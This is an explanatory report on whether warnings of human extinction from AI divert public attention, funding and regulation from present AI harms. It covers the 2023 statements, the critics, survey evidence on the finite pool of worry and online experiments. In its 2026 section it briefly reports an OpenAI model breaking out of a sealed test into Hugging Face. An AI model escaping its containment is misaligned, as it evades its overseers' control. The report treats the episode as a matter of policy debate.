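# Whether warnings of human extinction from AI draw attention, money and regulation away from present harms

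## The claim, and the warnings that prompted it

Since 2023, a number of researchers, editors and campaigners have argued that public warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) distract from the damage AI already does. They say the warnings make people worry less about that damage, lead funders to pay for less work on it, let companies escape blame for it and cause legislatures to neglect it. This is the distraction hypothesis. Its opponents reply that the two concerns do not compete, or that attention to one brings attention to the other. Most people on either side have presented their view as obvious.

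Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People in this debate usually have one of two scenarios in mind. Developers might build systems that are more capable than any human and pursue goals nobody intended, and then lose the ability to correct them or switch them off. Or someone might use AI to do something they otherwise couldn't, such as engineer a pathogen that kills most of the population. In this report, an extinction warning is any public statement that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

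Present harms are the ones AI systems already cause or are about to cause. Detroit police arrested a man named Robert Williams after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a surveillance image, and he spent 30 hours in jail. It was the first known case of its kind, according to the Masters of Scale podcast episode *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, and others followed. The AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* also cites people who wrongly lost health-care coverage, and people who stayed in custody because of an algorithm that supposedly predicted criminality. Present harms also include fraud, deepfakes, surveillance and job loss.

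Two research communities have formed around these worries. AI safety researchers focus on catastrophic risk and on keeping control of advanced systems, while AI ethics researchers focus on fairness, rights and accountability. Some people work in both, but each community has its own institutes, conferences and funders, and in 2023 the two quarrelled publicly.

### The warnings of 2023

The quarrel began in March 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in the AI safety camp. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. By early May the institute counted 27,565 signatures.

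The letter warns of propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization", so its reputation as a doomsday document is only partly fair. Its demands include watermarks for synthetic media, independent audits and liability for harm. The first reference in its first footnote is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days of the letter's publication, Bender and Gebru were among its fiercest critics.

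In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, announced that he was leaving Google. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Hinton thought a pause was "utterly unrealistic", but Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that AI was an existential risk close enough to justify "putting a lot of resources" into working out a response. Critics would soon ask whose money and effort this would take.

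The most famous warning followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement was only 22 words long because the signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with the editor John Mecklin.

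The organisers' press release calls it crucial to address the harmful effects of AI that people around the world already feel. But they also thought that people found extinction hard to raise. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), describes the sentence as a way to overcome that obstacle. Like the people focused on present harms, the organisers believed that their own topic was neglected.

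### What each critic feared losing

Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them and steered the discussion towards imaginary machines. Meanwhile, they wrote, companies were exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power in a few hands. They overstated their case in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it does address synthetic media, which is on their own list. But it does not address exploited workers or stolen data.

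Their other objection was about responsibility. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the software look responsible, when accountability belongs with the people who build it. This objection doesn't depend on how much attention present harms get. If they are right, the public could worry about AI as much as before and still direct its anger at the software instead of its builders.

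Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and a former Google researcher, was mainly concerned with corporate power. In a Fast Company interview just after Hinton's departure, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she compared the alarm to children frightening one another with ghost stories. She thought it distracted people from the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on AI's harms, and Whittaker complained that she had seen no support from Hinton when colleagues took such risks. Hinton had since told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker answered that the harms are existential for the people they affect most, including Black people, women, disabled people and precarious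 workers.

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies the auditing of AI systems, said in June 2023 that a science-fiction narrative draws people's effort away from tractable problems they could start on today. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and whose research exposed racial and gender bias in face-analysis software, made a narrower complaint that October than retellings often suggest. She objected to people who minimise existing harms by ranking hypothetical ones above them, because doing so shifts resources and legislative attention. Hinton's remark about Gebru comes close to minimising existing harms in this way, but the Center for AI Safety's press release does not.

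Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute treated attention as the scarce resource. Experts had warned of real and present risks for years, they wrote, and people should focus on those instead of "sci-fi" "dressed up as science" (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023). In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked why extinction from AI should rank as urgent during a pandemic, when war in Ukraine made nuclear conflict an imminent threat and climate change was very likely under way. On their account, the public might be distracted from problems that have no connection with AI.

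The most prominent statement of the case was a late-June editorial in *Nature*, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes its central charges. The editors called the extinction story a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention from the real issues. They added that the picture of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". These charges describe three separate effects: lost attention, more capital for the companies, and weaker regulation. The third fits poorly with other critics' charge of regulatory capture, according to which the firms wanted regulation and hoped to shape it.

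Not everyone who rejected extinction warnings was concerned about present harms. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, compared Whittaker with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who also thought the extinction camp unscientific. Andreessen wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could, and he dismissed worries about bias and hate speech too. In November Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges". The distraction argument therefore also came from within the industry, from the company whose leaders were not on the Center for AI Safety's list.

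Replies from the safety side came over the summer. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that the danger of catastrophe was no reason to stop talking about present harms. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered the editorial directly, and Price later developed the reply alone. Huw Price is a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and signed the pause letter, so he is not neutral. He argues from a rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everybody. He says *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to rule out the danger with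 that much certainty.

This is a strong defence of taking extinction seriously, but it barely addresses the sleight-of-hand charge. Price grants that time and money are finite and recommends a "joined-up approach" to both kinds of risk, though he does not try to show that the warnings had taken nothing away from work on present harms.

### The dispute returns in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of that outcome above 10 per cent within ten years. His post drew more than 37 million views. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure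 was "not unreasonable", as Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, then issued his own statement on the risks of AI. Hinton, Bengio and scientists from the laboratories also released a joint paper before the end of the month.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied to Coxon within days. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that people in the laboratories mean what they say. But he argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear each warning as an advertisement for the product. Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023 and now lists it among the doomers' publicity successes. His claim differs somewhat from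 the one critics made in 2023, because money could flow to the companies without reducing the money or time spent on present harms. Investors also had other reasons to fund AI over that decade, so the timing alone cannot show that the warnings attracted the money.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) took up the older argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He names fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breach of copyright and the use of deepfakes against democracy as dangers that need urgent legislation. He borrows from Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, the idea that extinction claims may create a "smokescreen" for the real dangers whether or not anyone intends it. Like Marcus, Ball does not think the warnings are purely a marketing ploy.

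He also revives the 2023 objection about blame, this time with an example. That summer an OpenAI model broke out of what should have been a sealed test and got into the AI platform Hugging Face. Many reports described the model as "going rogue", and Ball complains that Amodei's statement treated the "agents" in it as something that occurs in nature, like a virus. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and mistakenly left a route to the internet open. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the same episode. One side sees it as an early loss of control and the other as corporate carelessness. Because the harm had already happened, the line between present and future dangers is harder to draw than it was in 2023.

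### Four claims in one

"Distraction" covers at least four different effects, and critics often slide from one to another within a paragraph:

- Warnings change what the public worries about, so that people care less about present harms.
- They change what research gets funded, so that grants and careers move from fairness and accountability to catastrophic risk.
- They change what companies do, so that firms work on hypothetical dangers and neglect the harm their products cause now.
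- They change what governments regulate, so that officials and legislators spend limited time on the wrong problem.

Warnings of extinction could divert attention, money or regulation, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. Newspaper readers may not have a fixed amount of worry, so an extinction story might make them more anxious about AI in general. A foundation has a fixed budget, so a grant for work on extinction risk leaves less for other work. A legislature might pass laws on deepfakes and catastrophic risk in the same session, or might run out of time for either.

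Each of the four claims is also about what would have happened otherwise. The 2023 warnings came during a boom in interest in AI, so even if concern about bias or fraud rose after that spring, it might have risen more without the warnings. A rise therefore does not refute the critics, just as a fall would not prove them right.

Whether the warnings are true is a separate question from whether they divert attention and money from present harms. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport answered the Anthropic employees by denying that their company or OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. If he is right, the warnings are mistaken, but they may not have diverted anyone from anything. Accurate warnings could still have diverted money from work on wrongful arrests. Their truth does matter for judging such an effect, because moving a research grant from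 work on biased software to preventing extinction is a waste if the danger is imaginary, but may be worthwhile if it is real. Two people can therefore agree on where attention and money went and still disagree about whether to call it a distraction.

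## When concern about one danger reduces concern about another

Critics mostly made the distraction charge in interviews and opinion pieces, where they didn't have to state their premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, mostly philosophers at European universities, reconstructed the charge as a formal argument and checked each step. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is not a neutral judge of whether such letters do harm.

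Their reconstruction has two premises. According to the first, public discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist one day.

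The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues then ask three questions about each effect, and a critic needs a yes to all of them: does the effect exist, did talk of existential risk cause it, and would it take attention or effort away from present harms?

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase. They think ChatGPT explains it better, because the product attracted investors and also made more people worry about where AI was heading. They add that investment could also pay for work on present problems, which is true but optimistic, since people who invest in AI companies are mostly paying for more AI.

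Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent in AI policy, but executives were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played down the risks. They find little evidence of a pattern in how companies talk about the future. One of their counterexamples is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called the biased and historically inaccurate output of the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This single case is weak evidence of what companies prefer to discuss when no scandal forces them to respond. For politicians, Swoboda and colleagues point to laws and orders on deepfakes, fraud and bias from the same period.

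They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but concede that the warnings could cause some distraction. As an example of a trade-off, they say that someone worried about current harms might want developers to start by removing bias and toxic material from training data, while on some accounts of existential risk that work would achieve nothing.

Swoboda and colleagues' verdict is fair to the argument they reconstructed, but the critics have a better one. The reconstruction depends on all four effects, whereas a critic needs to show only one. None of the four concerns what the public worries about or which research gets grants. Swoboda and colleagues address those topics only at the end, where they cite search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations, both from a single blog post. They also apply two standards of proof. They ask whether the warnings or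 ChatGPT caused a rise in investment, but they count a rise in interest in present harms as evidence against the distraction hypothesis, although ChatGPT could explain that rise just as well.

### Finite attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest argument for crowding out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. Three of them work at universities in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Swoboda and colleagues cite the essay only for its separate claim that humanity would get many chances to stop a dangerous AI.

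Richards and colleagues argue that resources and attention are both scarce. A government passes only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders pay for whatever society has identified as a priority. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole public can end up focused on the same issue. The Center for AI Safety's statement called for preventing extinction from AI to become a global priority, and Richards and colleagues take the word "priority" literally. If extinction moves up the list, they argue, then AI's effects on workers, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decision-making must get less attention and fewer resources. They draw a comparison with asteroids. A strike could wipe out humanity, yet societies spend little on preventing one because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

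Even if attention is scarce, a newspaper that runs a story on extinction might drop one on migration rather than one on biased hiring software. Richards and colleagues say that climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration could lose out, and if those topics bear the whole loss, present AI harms lose nothing. The habit of taking cues from others could even help present harms get coverage, since an editor may want more AI stories of every kind once everyone is talking about AI. Richards and colleagues partly concede this. They think talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, although they worry that it may backfire.

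They also claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This asymmetry depends on the assumption that remedies for present problems also protect people against distant ones. Finite attention can't explain it, because an hour spent on biased software is equally an hour not spent on extinction. Their example of a remedy that does both is teaching people to resist today's AI-assisted scammers, which they think is the obvious defence against a superintelligence that might try to talk humans into building it a power station.

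*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats Whittaker's complaint that the warnings hide corporate power, and credits it to her and Shoshana Zuboff. Counting articles about AI would not detect that kind of distraction.

### The finite pool of worry

In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber developed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It holds that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so a new worry pushes out an old one. Research found that during the 2008 recession people became less concerned about climate change and expressed more doubt that it was real or serious, which seemed to support the hypothesis.

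The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test of the "finite pool of worry". If such a pool exists, the pandemic should have left people with less worry for climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, and 1,858 of them answered again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021).

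Concern about climate change barely fell. Answers to three of four questions about how serious it is did not change significantly. On the fourth, ratings of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had become very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

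Evensen and colleagues also collected almost 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064% in the six months after.

In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested whether worrying more about one threat leaves less worry for others (the "finite pool of worry") and whether paying more attention to one threat leaves less attention for others (the "finite pool of attention"). As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a limit on attention, but that the evidence for a limit on worry is thin. Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports the same pattern for terrorism.

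Warnings of extinction from AI could push stories about wrongful arrests off the front page without making readers any less worried about wrongful arrests. Researchers who surveyed readers would then find no distraction, while those who counted headlines would find plenty, and both would be right. Which measure matters more depends on who is supposed to act. A legislator short of time may respond to the headlines even if voters' opinions haven't changed.

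The pandemic results are not conclusive. Evensen and colleagues had no comparison group that lived through the same 14 months without COVID-19. That period also included youth climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, which might have raised concern about climate change and hidden a fall. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because people who had heard of those events did not change their views more than others. The wider evidence is mixed. According to the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, some studies found that worry about climate change did fall during the pandemic, and others found that it falls during armed conflicts.

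The pandemic studies are also an imperfect comparison for AI. They looked at whether an immediate threat displaced worry about a slower one, whereas the distraction hypothesis says that a speculative future danger displaces concern about harm that is already happening. If even a pandemic couldn't displace worry about the climate, a hypothetical danger from AI seems unlikely to displace worry about one's job. But Evensen and colleagues suggest that worry about climate change persisted because it had become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry over the previous decade. Most people in 2023 had not worried about biased algorithms for that long, and a newer concern might be easier to displace, as concern about climate change perhaps was in 2008.

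Both dangers also come from the same technology, whereas a virus and a warming planet have little to do with each other. Someone who hears that AI might kill everybody may well trust it less to screen job applicants. Researchers call this spread of worry from one threat to another affect generalisation. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts it with the finite pool of worry and adds a third possibility, in which people under pressure deliberately compare several dangers and decide to put up with the chronic ones for now. These hypotheses make different predictions about AI. Testing them requires experiments on AI warnings, since the climate literature can't show which is right.

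### Growth can hide a loss

Even perfect data on coverage would be easy to misread. Suppose newspapers publish *T* articles a month on the dangers of AI, with a share *s* about extinction and the rest about present harms. Then present harms get (1 − *s*)*T* articles a month.

Suppose that 100 articles about AI appeared before the warnings and 300 after, and that the share about extinction rose from 10% to 40%, with the rest covering present harms. Coverage of present harms would double, from 90 articles to 180, even though extinction's share quadrupled. Total coverage tripled in this example, but growth by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 would have been enough to keep present harms at 90 articles.

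Coverage of present harms doubled that month, but it might have grown more without the warnings, because AI was booming anyway. Suppose that without any warnings total coverage would have reached 250 articles, with a tenth still about extinction. Present harms would then have had 225 articles, 45 more than they did. The warnings would therefore have reduced coverage of present harms by a fifth.

| | Total articles (*T*) | Share on extinction (*s*) | Articles on present harms |
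|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 100 | 0.1 | 90 |
| After the warnings | 300 | 0.4 | 180 |
| Same month without warnings, strong boom | 250 | 0.1 | 225 |
| Same month without warnings, weak boom | 150 | 0.1 | 135 |

The last row changes only the guess about how much coverage the boom would have produced without the warnings. If that total was 150 articles, present harms would have had 135 of them, and the warnings added 45. A researcher who looks only at the first two rows can't tell whether present harms gained 45 articles or lost 45. If the total without the warnings was 200, the warnings made no difference to present harms, since 0.9 × 200 = 180. So the factor of 1.5 applies only to growth the warnings caused (from 200 to 300), not to growth that would have happened anyway.

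The search trends that Swoboda and colleagues cite correspond only to the first two rows.

Shares can mislead in the opposite direction. If *s* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, critics may complain that extinction has taken over the debate, even if every topic gained in absolute terms. Climate's share of UK tweets, however, fell by far more than dilution by tweets containing "covid" can explain. Those tweets made up only about 1.5% of the total, so adding them to an unchanged conversation would have lowered the climate share from 0.145% to about 0.143%, though plenty of pandemic tweets surely never used the word.

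The model is crude because it leaves out articles that discuss both dangers, as many reports on the pause letter did, and counts a paragraph in a local paper the same as a front page. But it helps separate attention from money. For a foundation with a fixed budget, *T* cannot grow. If the budget is 100 and the share for extinction rises from 0.1 to 0.4, funding for work on present harms falls from 90 to 60. The warnings could help in that case only if they brought in new donors.

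### Shared remedies and conflicting ones

How much the two concerns compete also depends on what people want done. If one measure protects against both dangers, attention to either will help get it adopted. Independent audits are a good candidate, because a law that makes developers open their systems to outside inspectors lets some check for racial bias and others check whether the systems help people make weapons. Incident reporting is another, since the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would belong in an official register whichever side is right about it. Liability makes a company pay for the harm its product does, regardless of which research community predicted it.

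These measures all act on the developer and don't specify what might go wrong. That helps explain why the pause letter called for audits and liability and its fiercest critics also demanded accountability. Price, drawing on Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, adds that choices people make about a technology now can heavily constrain their choices later. A government inspectorate set up to deal with discrimination would already have staff and legal powers if a worse problem arose.

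But a legal power that covers both dangers still requires different work for each. Testing a hiring tool for bias requires data on who applied and who got the job, while testing whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen requires biologists. Liability works best when there is a survivor to sue and the company can pay damages. It addresses extinction only indirectly, by making developers careful about smaller accidents.

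The same research can also address both present harms and existential risk. Richards and colleagues don't want all research on existential risk to stop, because they expect work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems to be useful in the short term. But they think this work can be justified without mentioning extinction.

The two concerns clash most clearly over open release. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it or modify it. Nobody can recall them afterwards. Richards and colleagues say that restricting such releases makes sense if the fear is an autonomous system beyond human control, but they think the same restrictions could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies. A researcher studying a model for bias can do far more with the weights than with a chat window, and a small firm that can download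 a good model doesn't have to rent one from a large company. But present harms also give reasons for closing models, because no company can refuse a request for a deepfake when the person asking runs the software at home.

Another conflict is over which models to regulate. A rule aimed at catastrophe will tend to cover the largest and most capable systems, and the face-recognition software behind Robert Williams's arrest would have fallen far below that threshold. Swoboda and colleagues report that Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk partly on the grounds that its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. Separate laws for giant models and for face recognition would compete only for legislators' time. The two concerns can conflict more directly over open weights, because a government can't both allow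 and forbid the same release.

In some places, expertise is scarcer than legislative time. A regulator with ten people who can analyze a model in detail has to choose what they examine. Richards and colleagues give a more modest example, a questionnaire that asks researchers how their work might increase existential risk. Scientists who spend an afternoon on it may not ask whether their results are reproducible or whether their model amplifies social bias. The loss is small for an afternoon but large when a team of specialists spends a year on one kind of test.

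People who see no conflict often bring up the environment. Swoboda and colleagues compare the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised existential risk, with climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. They think international meetings will naturally favour global problems. That is a reasonable defence of a summit's agenda, but it doesn't show that ministers gave local problems as much time when they got home.

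Burning coal produces both soot and carbon dioxide, so someone who cares only about lungs and someone who cares only about the climate can both support closing a power station. A chimney filter that catches soot but lets carbon dioxide through would satisfy only the first. In AI policy, cleaning slurs out of training data is probably like the filter, since it addresses a present harm but not the risk of extinction. A strong inspectorate may be closer to closing the power station, because it could address both. The environmental case therefore shows that concerns about different dangers from one technology can coexist, but only so far as their remedies overlap. It also differs from AI in that there is a broad scientific consensus that the long-term danger is real.

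### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Some researchers think it is a mistake to separate the two concerns. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual scenario, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or disables humanity, "decisive". She contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust over the years until a triggering event causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

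She illustrates it with a story set in 2040, in which no one builds a superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of global wealth. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe anything they read turn on one another, and governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

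Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made a related argument before the famous warnings, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They propose that AI which already exists can be an existential risk factor, meaning something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push them to use nuclear or biological weapons. A race between states to lead in AI could make cooperation harder and tempt developers to skip precautions. They also worry about companies that governments struggle to control. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

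On this account, the concentration of power that critics say is obscured by warnings of extinction is itself one of the things that could lead to extinction. A funder who cared only about human survival would then have reason to pay for work on surveillance, disinformation and corporate power, so efforts to prevent extinction and efforts to address present harms would compete less.

How much of it disappears depends on how plausible these pathways are, and neither work estimates that. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call theirs a hypothesis. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but it gives little reason to think the world couldn't recover from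 one. Her scenario also depends on a decisive event, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents.

The accumulative view also has a drawback for people who work on present harms. Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications, and her scenario covers only those that could damage whole systems. An insecure power grid qualifies, but one man's wrongful arrest would add little or nothing beyond a slight increase in public distrust. If funders adopted this view, they might rank present harms by how much each adds to the chance of collapse, and harms to small or powerless groups could end up near the bottom. Buolamwini objected to this sort of ranking in 2023. Whittaker's claim that such harms are existential for the people who suffer them rests instead on the idea that they matter whether or not they threaten anyone else.

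The two kinds of risk also call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control for decisive risk, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. Accumulative risk needs many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She proposes having both, in tiers. This is a sensible design, but the regulator with ten specialists still has to decide how many to assign to each tier.

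### Whether the dispute is really about the size of the risks

Some people on the safety side think the argument about distraction draws attention away from the disagreement it stems from, which is about how big the risks are. They believe nobody would complain that extinction got too much attention if everyone accepted that AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing them within a few decades. They also think the subject would get no support if everyone were sure the chance was negligible.

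The published arguments partly support this. Richards and colleagues base their case on the claim that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely". They compare the opposing view to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation would justify giving up everything else to avoid it. Price considers a similar objection and answers that it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny".

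Price also thinks the burden of proof is unequal, but in favour of the side that Richards and colleagues oppose. Criminal courts demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so serious a mistake, and he argues that wrongly dismissing an extinction risk is so serious that the dismissers should have to prove their case. The two positions are closer than they sound. Price's rule is for deciding when a risk is too serious to ignore, and Richards and colleagues don't propose to ignore this one, since they want some of the research to continue. They object to making it a global priority, but neither they nor Price's rule specifies how much money it should get.

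If both sides agreed on the odds of extinction, they would still disagree about more than what the warnings displaced. Two funders could both put the chance of extinction at 1% and disagree about a $10 million research programme, because one believes it would lower the chance to 0.99% and the other believes nobody knows enough yet to lower it at all. Raji's complaint in 2023 was largely of this kind, because she wanted people to work on problems they could start solving now. Whittaker's complaint about who controls AI would also still apply, since a real danger of extinction would make it matter more who decides.

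It may also be impossible to agree on the odds before discussing priorities. AlgorithmWatch argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that the use of probabilities in these arguments gives a false impression of rigour and hides ignorance about the future. It also objects that people first present human-level AI as a speculative possibility, then treat its arrival as a fixed assumption behind every other policy choice. Price answers that risk managers nearly always work with rough and contested estimates, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He is right that governments can't wait for precise numbers, but if people have to agree on the numbers first, they will probably never discuss priorities.

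## Experiments on how extinction warnings change public concern

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the most direct test of whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Unlike counts of articles and searches, an experiment can compare people who got the warning with similar people who did not.

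Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. A second read five about harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the quality and sensationalism of the writing similar across topics.

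Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In February, 3,000 Americans said how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi call this a measure of capability, but realised afterwards that it may mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

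Hoes and Gilardi also preregistered the experiments, which means they wrote down their predictions, 69 in all, before collecting the data. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. With 69 tests, three or four would be expected to pass that threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore also report adjusted p-values, which make it harder for a result to count as significant. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's.

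| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
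| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. In the February experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, and that increase held after the adjustment. The June increases were smaller and did not hold after the adjustment. These results seem to fit the idea that worry spreads from one danger to another better than the idea of a finite pool of worry, though only one of the three is strong.

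The June figures allow a rough test of the finite pool. If all the extra worry about catastrophe had replaced worry about present harms, the capability rating for present harms should have fallen by about 0.31 on the ten-point scale. It rose by 0.14, and the published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so a complete trade-off is very unlikely. If only a third of the extra worry had replaced worry about present harms, the rating would have fallen by about 0.10, which is just within the margin. The five-point version of the question was more precise and rules out even that, at least before the adjustment for multiple tests.

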